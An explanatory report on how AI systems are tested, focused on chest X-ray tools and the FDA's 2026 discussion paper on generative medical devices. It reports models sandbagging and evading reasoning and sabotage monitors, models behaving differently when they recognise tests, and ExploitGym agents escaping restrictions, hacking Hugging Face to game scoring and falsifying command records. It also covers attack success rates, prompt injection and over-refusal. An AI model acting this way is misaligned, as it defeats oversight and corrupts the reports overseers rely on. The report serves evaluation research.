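Mondal and Bhardwaj want evaluators to measure what happens to users instead of judging outputs alone. They collected more than two dozen cases in which good test results did not lead to real benefits. Several concern scorers, including Epic's sepsis model and the software that predicted health care costs, so the problem extends beyond generative models. They define a system's utility as the change in a person's ability to reach a goal:

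utility = capability after using the system − capability before.

One approach judges capability by several measures, such as the quality of decisions and how well people work without help, and the results can differ between groups of users. In a hypothetical example, a company is considering a coding assistant for 5,000 engineers. The seller reports a pass@k of 89% and says that engineers finish tasks 32% faster. Those figures don't show whether junior engineers learn less or whether security engineers have more faults to fix.

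The measured benefit of a tool depends on the baseline. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 80 of 100 collapsed lungs. After a year with the report drafter, she finds 88 with its help but only 75 without it. With the drafter, she finds eight more than she did a year ago and 13 more than she now finds alone, but five of those 13 come from the decline in her own skill. A test of the drafter's reports would not detect that decline.

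A simple before-and-after comparison would also include the effects of anything else that changed during the year, such as better X-ray machines. To isolate the drafter's effect, the hospital would need a similar group of radiologists who worked without it. Such a study takes so long that the developer may replace the model before it ends. Mondal and Bhardwaj suggest simulated users and quicker substitute measures to make the approach practical, but evaluators would first have to show that these predict what happens to real users.

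## What can tests establish about safety?

The yes/no software can make only two kinds of mistake, a miss and a false alarm, and a hospital can decide in advance how bad each is. In the earlier example with 1% prevalence, the software makes one miss and raises about 50 false alarms per 1,000 films. If a miss is as bad as 49 false alarms, the expected harm per 1,000 films equals that of about 99 false alarms. The estimate holds for future patients if their films resemble those in the test.

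Nobody can list the report drafter's possible mistakes in this way. Testers have to decide what counts as harm, find inputs that might cause it and judge each output, and they can go wrong at every step.

### When a test finds no failures

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of the rule of three. If *n* independent trials produce no failures and *n* is above 30, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

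The 3 comes from a calculation. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For small *p*, this falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about −ln 0.05, or 3.0. A failure rate above about 3/*n* would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.1%, which would mean 10,000 failures over 10 million uses. The rate could also be zero, and the tests can't distinguish between the two.

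A classifier's different kinds of mistakes need to be counted separately. If the yes/no software makes no mistakes on 3,000 films and 1% of them show a collapsed lung, it had only 30 chances to miss one, so its miss rate could be as high as about 10%.

The trials also have to be independent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a standard correction for tests that come in related groups, such as several films of one patient or several rewordings of one request. The correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the group size and ρ is the correlation within each group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 3,000 tests count as about 1,580 and the limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.19%. Kaur treats this as an approximation, but the limit certainly rises, because related tests always provide less information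 than independent ones.

### Deliberately altered inputs

Even a narrow system can fail far more often than it did in testing if someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Researchers have known for more than a decade that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can make an accurate classifier give a confident wrong answer. Such images almost never occur by chance. If one in a billion slight changes to a film would reverse the software's answer, 3,000 random tests would almost certainly miss them all, but someone searching for such a change might find one for every film.

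The rule of three fails here because it limits the failure rate only for the kind of inputs that testers sampled. Kaur points out that a clean result on one set of inputs puts no upper limit on the failure rate for another, unless there is reason to think the two are alike. Hospitals may rarely see doctored X-rays, but spam filter developers have to expect senders to rewrite their messages until they get through.

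Evaluators can still measure how well a classifier resists small changes to an X-ray. They limit how much the image may change, search within that limit for the most damaging change, and count the X-ray as a failure if they find a change that makes the classifier wrong. The original label remains valid because a faint change to the image doesn't affect whether the patient's lung has collapsed. If the search finds nothing, a better search might still succeed, although for some networks and very small changes a mathematical proof can rule this out. Both the search and the proof cover only the kind of change that the evaluators allowed, so a classifier that resists faint noise may still fail on a rotated X-ray.

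### Deciding what counts as harm

People who use generative models choose their own inputs, and the same output may be harmless in one case and harmful in another. "No pneumothorax" is a correct finding for many chest X-rays, but a dangerous one when the patient has a collapsed lung. With a general-purpose chatbot, harm can also depend on who is asking and why. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's flagship model, describes tests on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals a harmful intention.

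Serious harm is rare in ordinary conversations, so testers often collect difficult requests instead, which produce enough failures to measure. OpenAI does this for several of its tests and warns that the error rates do not represent average use.

The collected requests may also fail to represent the intended harm. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published set of 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. The models in the original project had complied with 31% to 52% of them without any manipulation. But one request asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A model that answered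 all ten would have a failure rate of 100%, although at least two of its answers were acceptable.

Each answer then has to be graded, usually by a judge model or a classifier. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviews 76 papers on red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Many of those papers took their definition of success from an earlier dataset or grader without stating it. In the paper's own test, eight graders scored the same outputs, and the measured failure rate depended on the grader and the cutoff. In one comparison, which of two models looked safer also depended on them. The test used only two models and English requests from one dataset, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

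### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

Grader errors matter most when harm is rare. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, and a grader catches 90% of the harmful answers but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The measured rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 99.9% = 1.09%,

or nearly eleven times the true rate. Among 100,000 answers, the grader flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones.

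An evaluator who knows both of the grader's rates can reverse the calculation:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

Here that is (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), which gives back 0.1%. But the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small mistake in the false-alarm rate has a large effect:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|
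| 0.8% | 0.32% |
| 0.9% | 0.21% |
| 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1.1% | Below zero |

To estimate the false-alarm rate, people would have to check the grader on a sample of harmless answers. With 1,000 answers, the standard error would be about 0.3 percentage points, three times the harm rate the evaluator wants to measure. Reducing the error to 0.05 points would take about 40,000 answers. Having people review the 1,089 flagged answers would take much less work and remove the false alarms directly. The evaluator would then have 90 confirmed harms and would still need the grader's catch rate to estimate how many harms the grader missed.

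The correction also fails if the grader's rates were measured on a different kind of answer. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both give harmful answers half the time, and the grader judges about 80% of each system's answers correctly, but the measured harm rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the grader catches 76% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones for one system, compared with 90% and 30% for the other. Evaluators therefore need to check the grader separately on each system they compare. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which two graders often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this error with other models.

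### Comparing adversarial tests

Researchers usually report red-teaming results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which they got the model to misbehave. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, comparing such rates is valid only if the quantities they estimate are meaningful to compare and each test measures its quantity accurately.

One published comparison of two methods fails the first condition. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%, but the researchers drew 392 answers to each request with one method and only one with the other. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the pass@k formula gives a 98% chance of at least one harmful answer in 392. The difference in success rates could therefore come mostly from the number of attempts.

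Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of repetition alone by drawing 50 answers to each of 160 unmodified requests from an older model, Llama 2. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best specialised method in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, although with a different grader. A single attempt had succeeded on 31%.

The same arithmetic applies to a model's defences. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's resistance to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document try to redirect a model. The defence succeeded 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23% for the previous model. If every attempt were independent and equally difficult, Astra would withstand 100 attempts in a row about 81% of the time and 1,000 attempts about 12% of the time. Real attempts differ in difficulty, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the chance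 of at least one failure grows with repeated attempts. In its tests of longer conversations, OpenAI counts the defence as successful only if it holds in every one of a given number of attempts.

A safety report may count the requests that led to harmful responses without giving the number of harmful responses. Kaur discusses a report in which Anthropic's Claude 2 gave at least one harmful response to four of 328 requests. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each request but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can calculate that about 1.2% of requests led to a harmful response, but not what share of responses were harmful, which is what a user would experience.

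### Harms too rare for an ordinary test

Public test sets are large enough to detect common harms. Kaur calculates how often a model would pass AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, without a single failure, and how many independent requests would reduce that chance to below 5%:

| True harm rate | Chance of no failures in 520 | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 |
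| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 |

A clean result on AdvBench is therefore good evidence against a harm rate of 1%, but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%. Kaur warns against dismissing such tests altogether, because their value depends on the claim being tested. If the only possible harm rates were 1% and 0.5%, a clean result would multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. It would multiply the odds by only 1.3 if the possible rates were 0.1% and 0.05%.

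All of this assumes that the test requests resemble those a system receives in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another public set with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test requests were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test sets match the requests of people who intend harm.

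Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get more information from each request. A request that produces a safe answer today may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. They measure that chance, which they call the elicitation probability, and use it to predict how bad the worst request will be in a much larger set. Their method has four steps:

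1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every test request, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer from the model's token probabilities.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* does.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher.
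4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in use.

In a simplified example, −log *p* is 8 for the top request in 100 and 4 for the top request in 1,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.03% and 1.8%. If −log *p* keeps halving with each tenfold increase in requests, it will be 2 for the top request in 10,000 and 1 for the top request in 100,000, or probabilities of about 14% and 37%. No request in the test was likely to cause harm, but the forecast is that wider use will include requests that are much more likely to cause it.

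Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on attempts to get dangerous chemical and biological information from Claude models. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all combinations of sizes and models, 72% were. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the top ten.

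Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence because that takes little compute. A smaller experiment, closer to real use, sampled many answers to each request and searched them for a keyword. There, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half. The method also had some success with multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, but a model's choices on such questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended situations.

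The forecasts cover at most a thousand times as many requests as the test set, while a popular chatbot may receive billions. They also assume that future requests come from the same source as the test ones. That may be reasonable for ordinary customers, but people who want harmful answers can change their requests when the old ones fail.

### Abilities that a test did not find

A classifier can do only one task, and its test exercises that task. With a general-purpose model, testers may fail to find an ability because the model lacks it, or because they used the wrong instructions, gave it too little time or left out a tool it needed. A single reproducible success proves that the model has the ability. If the testers' method seldom works, a capable model is nearly as likely to fail as an incapable one.

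A failed attempt is informative only if the same method would probably have succeeded on a capable model. In one of Kaur's illustrations, skilled testers succeed in 90% of their campaigns against a dangerous model and 10% against an acceptable one, so one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If they succeeded in 85% of campaigns against an acceptable model, one failure would divide those odds by only 1.5. A campaign counts as one trial even if it contains a hundred requests, because the testers base each request on the answers to earlier ones.

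Testers can measure how often a method works by trying it on a model known to have the ability. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the success rate on them.

A model could also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform without attracting attention, the model evaded detection by software that monitors its written reasoning. This result shows that Astra can hide an ability when told to, but not that it does so unprompted.

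### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently when tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell the records of 413 test sessions from those of 333 real ones. Their AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model had the highest score.

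These scores depend on the method. Li and colleagues chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, since the wording that worked best for one model could be nearly useless for another. All the models tended to see sessions from Claude models as more realistic, so the choice of real sessions could change the ranking. The researchers also asked the models directly, which measures whether they can recognise a test, not whether they normally think about being tested or act on it.

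Test results could be far off if a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it believes a situation is real and never when it believes it is in a test. If it recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real situations for tests, it will misbehave in 2% of tests and 8% of real situations. Tests could also overstate misbehaviour, because a model might behave worse in a test if it thinks its actions have no real consequences.

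In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that extra training had reduced covert rule-breaking by the model o3 from 13% to 0.4% of tests. But models broke rules less when they realised they were being tested, and the organisations could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

The problem recurred when Apollo tested Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's safety report, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no serious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo expected to learn little without substantial further experiments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the evaluator declined to issue an assessment. Anthropic then suppressed the model's internal representation of being in a test, and misbehaviour rose moderately. This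 suggests that the ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was.

Newer findings are mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which saying they were being tested had little effect on how reasoning models behaved. Another found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. A model may therefore mention a test and still behave as usual, or notice a test without mentioning it.

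### Actions that no test designer had listed

A test's scoring covers only the outcomes its designers thought of. In July 2026, OpenAI gave several models a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each copy of a model worked as an agent, meaning it could run programs as well as write text. Each agent had to find a weakness in a piece of software and exploit it to obtain a hidden answer. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, without internet access.

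OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents instead got around the restrictions, left messages for one another on an improvised board, and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. It found that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to find out how ExploitGym's scoring worked so they could trick it.

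OpenAI's scoring software checked for the hidden answer but not how an agent had obtained it. Many agents already had the answer through cheating but carried on because they wrongly believed the scorer would reject it. The break-in neither raised nor lowered their scores, so a table of results would have shown which tasks the agents completed but nothing about Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the activity after a security alert on 19 July.

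The choice of tasks also contributed to the incident. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had previously solved, and some of those may have no known solution. Of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board, 93% were from this unsolved group. The designers had included them to measure skill, but they also tested what an agent does when it can't succeed.

The agents also interfered with the records testers rely on. In more than 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the investigators received, an agent had deliberately produced a false record of what a command did. The examples the investigators saw were easy to spot, and they found no case where an agent had succeeded in changing the original transcripts.

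OpenAI has since built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, which were absent in July. A failure rate therefore describes the whole system in a particular setting. The risk to ChatGPT's users may be lower than a test of the bare model suggests, and a test of ChatGPT would reveal little about the same model running inside OpenAI without those protections.

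Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who carried out the inquiry, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Agents had already been using such message boards in training since May. The agreement also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so the inquiry did not test the hundredfold figure.

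### Classifiers that screen a generative model

Developers often add a classifier that blocks harmful requests before they reach a generative model, and another that blocks harmful answers before they reach the user. Evaluators can test these classifiers much as they would test other software that gives yes/no answers, by counting the harms they miss and the harmless requests they block.

In early 2025, Anthropic reported two results for classifiers guarding one of its Claude models. In an automated test with 10,000 requests written to get around the model's training, the share that succeeded fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. On a sample of real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points.

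A small error rate can still produce many wrongful refusals. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and its screen misses 4.4% of the harmful ones and refuses 0.38% of the rest. The screen would let 44 harmful requests through and refuse about 38,000 harmless ones, so about one refusal in 40 would be justified. XSTest, a public test of excessive caution, contains 250 safe requests. By the rule of three, a system that refused none of them could still refuse up to about 1.2% of safe requests, or 120,000 out of 10 million.

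The miss rate also depends on how hard people, or the model itself, try to avoid detection. When OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to commit certain acts of sabotage, the model sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. OpenAI says its current monitoring software would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But the company had studied the incident by then, and a monitor is likely to do better on a case its developers already know.

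A screen can be accurate on its own categories and still miss most of what makes an output unsafe. A classifier for weapons information would pass a radiology report that puts a right-sided collapsed lung on the left, because nothing in the text looks dangerous. A hospital could instead run the yes/no software on the same film and hold back any draft that disagrees with it about a collapse. If the drafter missed 10 of 100 collapsed lungs and the software caught 90% of those, one would get through. The real number would probably be higher, because both systems may miss the same faint collapses. The software also couldn't detect a collapse reported on the wrong side or an invented rib fracture.

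## How do regulators test each kind of system?

In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first medical AI system it allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the image. IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, the main cause of blindness in working-age Americans. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study behind that decision. No comparable procedure exists yet for a device that writes free text, and in August 2026 the FDA began asking the public what one should look like.

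### A trial with its pass marks fixed in advance

The maker of IDx-DR paid for the trial, and the researchers discussed its design and statistics with the FDA. An outside firm locked the system before the trial began and prevented the maker from accessing the software and results until the data were final.

Ten primary care practices enrolled 900 people with diabetes who had never been diagnosed with retinopathy. Staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training and took two pictures of each eye. The software first checked the quality of the pictures and prompted staff to retake them if necessary. It then gave one of three outputs: more than mild disease detected, not detected, or insufficient image quality.

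Specialist photographers used a different camera to take a second set of images that covered more than twice as much of the retina. Three experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these images on an established severity scale without seeing the software's results, and settled disagreements by majority vote. Disease counted as more than mild if it reached a fixed point on the scale or if there was swelling near the centre of the retina.

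To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 77.5%, and the researchers aimed for 85% and 82.5%:

| | Value to rule out | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The software found 173 of the 198 people with the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. The percentages in the table come from a statistical model, which for specificity corrects for the recruitment of extra high-risk patients partway through. Both results beat their targets. The trial ruled out a sensitivity of 75%, but it did not establish that the true figure is above 85%, because the confidence interval extends below that level.

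Another 33 people had a reference grade but received no diagnosis, because their pictures were not good enough. Ten of them had the disease, and counting those ten as missed would lower sensitivity to about 83%. A further 40 people had no complete reference grade. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that even if the software had been wrong about all 40, sensitivity would have been 80.7% and specificity 89.8%, still high enough for the trial to succeed.

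A nearly identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. The experts had graded the same pictures that the software analyzed, so disease visible only in better images would not have counted as a miss. The trial also enrolled patients as they came and used pictures taken by beginners, which made it a harder and more realistic test.

Such a trial is possible because everyone can agree beforehand on what counts as a correct answer. There is one question, and the output either matches an independent reference standard or does not. The quality check also limits the inputs. Two percentages can summarise the result, and a statistician can work out how many patients the trial needs. Other developers can reuse the design. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three pivotal studies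 of a competing system, which included more than 1,200 patients in total and also used a reading centre as the standard.

The single question also limits what the trial can establish. The software returned "not detected" for six participants whose eyes had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. That answer could not count as a mistake about glaucoma, because nobody had asked the software about it. A written report on the same eyes might be at fault for omitting the sign.

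### Why the FDA doubts that this method carries over

The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but most are not generative, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. On 18 August 2026, the agency released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it proposes no policy change. The agency also left open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses. *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*, a commentary on the legal news site Mondaq, argues that Congress would almost certainly have to change the law.

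Formal rules may take years. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance documents followed years later, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Rick Abramson, director of the FDA's digital health centre, has said that formal guidance is the goal, Mondaq reports.

The FDA's first concern is the range of things a generative device can do. It may accept open-ended requests, carry out several tasks at once and respond differently to similar inputs. Its behaviour can change when the manufacturer edits a prompt or when another company updates the underlying model. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA concluded that testing every conceivable input is impractical.

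The IDx-DR trial did not cover every possible photograph of a retina either, but its 819 patients could represent later patients because the question was the same for all of them and every answer was right or wrong. Users of a generative device may ask questions that no tester anticipated, and evaluators may disagree about whether an answer is good. The device's intended use, which a manufacturer has to define before it can design a trial, is also harder to define. At a public meeting in 2024, FDA official Aldo Badano listed defining intended use among the scientific challenges, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

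### Two axes of risk

The discussion paper places each function of a device on a grid. One axis is how independently the function acts. At the lowest level, it provides information, such as a score for heart disease risk. The higher levels, in order, are urging a particular action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

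Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reproduces the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department ranks high, even though both only provide information. Among unsupervised actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

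Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make a recommendation less directive. The FDA is also considering assessing whole conversations, because a conversation can drift from general information to instructions. The agency may treat functions for patients as riskier than the same functions for doctors, because patients are less able to notice a mistake. When a device advises people whether to seek care, the agency would count errors both when it sends people who don't need care and when it fails to send people who do. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists unnecessary treatment, anxiety and loss of trust among the harms of sending too many people to hospital.

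A device's place on the grid would determine how much evidence its maker has to provide. But Covington points out that the FDA does not state how much testing each region of the grid would require, or how the regions relate to the three existing risk classes for medical devices.

### Assessing a device as medicine assesses doctors

The FDA is considering a two-stage "competency assessment" for AI systems, with benchmarking followed by clinical confirmation. This is similar to how medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors. They examine a doctor's knowledge and reasoning, then supervise the doctor's work with patients, without testing every case the doctor might meet.

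Benchmarking means running many tests without patients. Innolitics lists ten areas to test. Three concern safety: recognising emergencies, staying within the device's purpose, and expressing the right amount of uncertainty. Four cover clinical skills, from medical knowledge and calculating doses to communicating with patients. Two cover reliability, including whether answers stay consistent when a tester repeats or rewords a question and whether they are equally good for different groups of patients. The last covers agents that plan and carry out several steps. Refusing too many legitimate requests would count as a failure, and so would confidently answering a question on which experts disagree.

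Manufacturers would have to test the finished product as they intend to sell it, since its instructions and safeguards can change how the underlying model behaves. They would set their methods and acceptance criteria in advance, and the graders, including any judge model, would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. The agency also warns about public benchmarks, because a model's training data may have included the questions.

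Clinical confirmation would show whether the device works in realistic conditions. The FDA describes five methods. The most demanding is a prospective study, which enrols patients and then follows what happens to them, and the FDA does not expect to require one for every device.

For outputs with no single right answer, the agency suggests comparing the device with clinicians. The comparison could be with the consensus of a qualified panel or with a median clinician in practice, and the choice could decide whether the device passes. Suppose a panel finds 100 collapsed lungs in a set of films, the median radiologist finds 85 of them, and a device that drafts reports finds 87. The device does better than the median radiologist but misses 13 cases that the panel found.

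Writing about IDx-DR, Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%, measured against the same severity scale. A device with a sensitivity of 75% would have exceeded all three averages but still failed the IDx-DR trial.

### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after it

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a generative device's benefits and risks before sale if its manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the main monitoring methods: repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watching for a decline in performance.

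Innolitics, which advises device makers, strongly favours less testing before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. It has promoted the idea since 2024, partly on the grounds that it would save those makers money. The scientific argument for the change is sound regardless. A study before release tests one version of a model on one group of patients, months before anyone uses it, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. The argument is especially strong for a device whose underlying model may change after the study ends.

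However, monitoring finds errors only after they have reached patients. Suppose 0.2% of a drafter's reports contain a serious error that the radiologist misses. A test of 500 reports before release would have about a 37% chance of containing no such errors. If hospitals then used the drafter for 100,000 reports a month, about 200 a month would contain one. Clinicians who reviewed a random 1% of all the reports would see about two of these errors a month. They would learn more each month than they could have from the original test, but they would not see the other 198 or so errors.

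Repeating the benchmarks would be cheaper, but it can detect only declines in what they measure. The manufacturer also has to know when to repeat them. Covington reports that the FDA asked how manufacturers could detect updates to another company's model, for example through contracts or technical controls. Model developers might also voluntarily submit confidential information that device makers could cite with permission. The FDA would still evaluate the finished device.

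### Testing the two X-ray systems

The yes/no software suits a trial like that of IDx-DR. Researchers could enrol patients as they arrive, use CT scans to establish who has a collapsed lung, and fix the threshold and both pass marks in advance. But the trial could need far more patients. The IDx-DR trial planned for 149 people with the disease, and nearly a quarter of its participants had it. If 1% of patients had a collapsed lung, a trial would need about 15,000 people to find as many cases. Researchers could make the trial smaller by adding known cases, but that could also make the test easier for the software.

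CXRDetectAI's test had the same basic parts, but it did not have to show that the software could replace a specialist, because CXRDetectAI only changes the order in which specialists read the films.

A report drafter might sit close to CXRDetectAI on the FDA's grid. Both give information to a specialist who makes the final decision, and missing a collapsed lung could have severe consequences in either case. Neither axis measures how many different outputs a device can produce, which is the main reason the drafter is harder to test. The difference would have to show up in the choice of tests. In benchmarking, evaluators could run the drafter repeatedly on the same film, or give it an X-ray of a hand to see whether it declines. The five methods of clinical confirmation might then look like this:

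| Method | Possible use with a report drafter |
|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Draft reports on archived films and check the findings against CT scans |
| Shadow deployment | Draft a report for every new film but hide it from the people treating the patient |
| Interviews with trained actors | Little use, since the drafter does not talk to patients |
| Grading by clinicians | Radiologists grade real cases without knowing who or what wrote each report |
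| Prospective study | Compare the final signed reports of radiologists with and without the drafter |

In *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation* (2024), Tanno and colleagues had a panel of radiologists compare clinicians' reports with those of a research system, Flamingo-CXR. At least half the panel rated the generated report as good as the clinician's or better for 56.1% of chest X-rays from intensive care and 77.7% of those from other patients. In the second group, this rose to 94% for X-rays with no relevant abnormality, so a test set with many normal X-rays would make the system look better.

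The panel also looked for clinically significant errors in the second group. It found them in 47.6% of the generated reports and 38.8% of the clinicians' reports. In 24.8% of cases both reports had such an error, in 22.8% only the generated report did, and in 14.0% only the clinician's did. The system could therefore do well in the vote and still make serious errors more often than the clinicians. A test that only requires a system to match ordinary practice might allow clinically significant errors in 38.8% of its reports.

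In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) studied an AI system that drafts radiograph reports and is in daily use at an American hospital system. Radiologists took an average of 160 seconds per radiograph with drafts and 189 seconds without. A review of 800 cases found no significant difference in clinical accuracy, although a sample of that size could miss a difference of a few percentage points. They also used the system to flag unexpected collapsed lungs, a narrow task for which they could report a sensitivity of 72.7% and a specificity of 99.9%.

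Only a study of signed reports can show how often radiologists correct an AI model's drafts. If the drafts miss 10 of 100 collapsed lungs and radiologists notice six of the omissions, four signed reports will be wrong. Radiologists who trusted the drafts more might notice only two, leaving eight wrong. Grading the drafts alone would not reveal this difference, because they are equally accurate in both cases.

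Two report drafters, Cognita Chest X-Ray and First Read, received Breakthrough Device Designation in 2026. The designation is not clearance for sale, so it does not show that either system has passed such a test. IDx-DR received both the designation and a separate authorisation, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*. Mondaq's account of the two drafters, published after the discussion paper, mentions their designations but no clearance.

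Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a product that uses a language model. According to the company, UpDoc converses with its user but follows a fixed medical protocol under a clinician's supervision. If so, it avoids much of the testing problem, because the protocol limits the range of decisions it can produce. The FDA-cleared chest X-ray software derived from a foundation model likewise returns a limited list of findings.

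### Responses and the missing pass mark

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, which gave widely differing advice. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that they came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks the FDA to refine them. The Chamber warns that poorly judged rules could delay useful products and discourage investment. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that groups representing providers want device makers to be responsible for the safety and performance of their products, because the makers are best able to evaluate them.

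If radiologists have to examine each film as carefully as they would without a draft, a system that drafts reports may save them little time. If they rely on the draft, some of its errors will probably reach patients, even though a doctor has signed every report.

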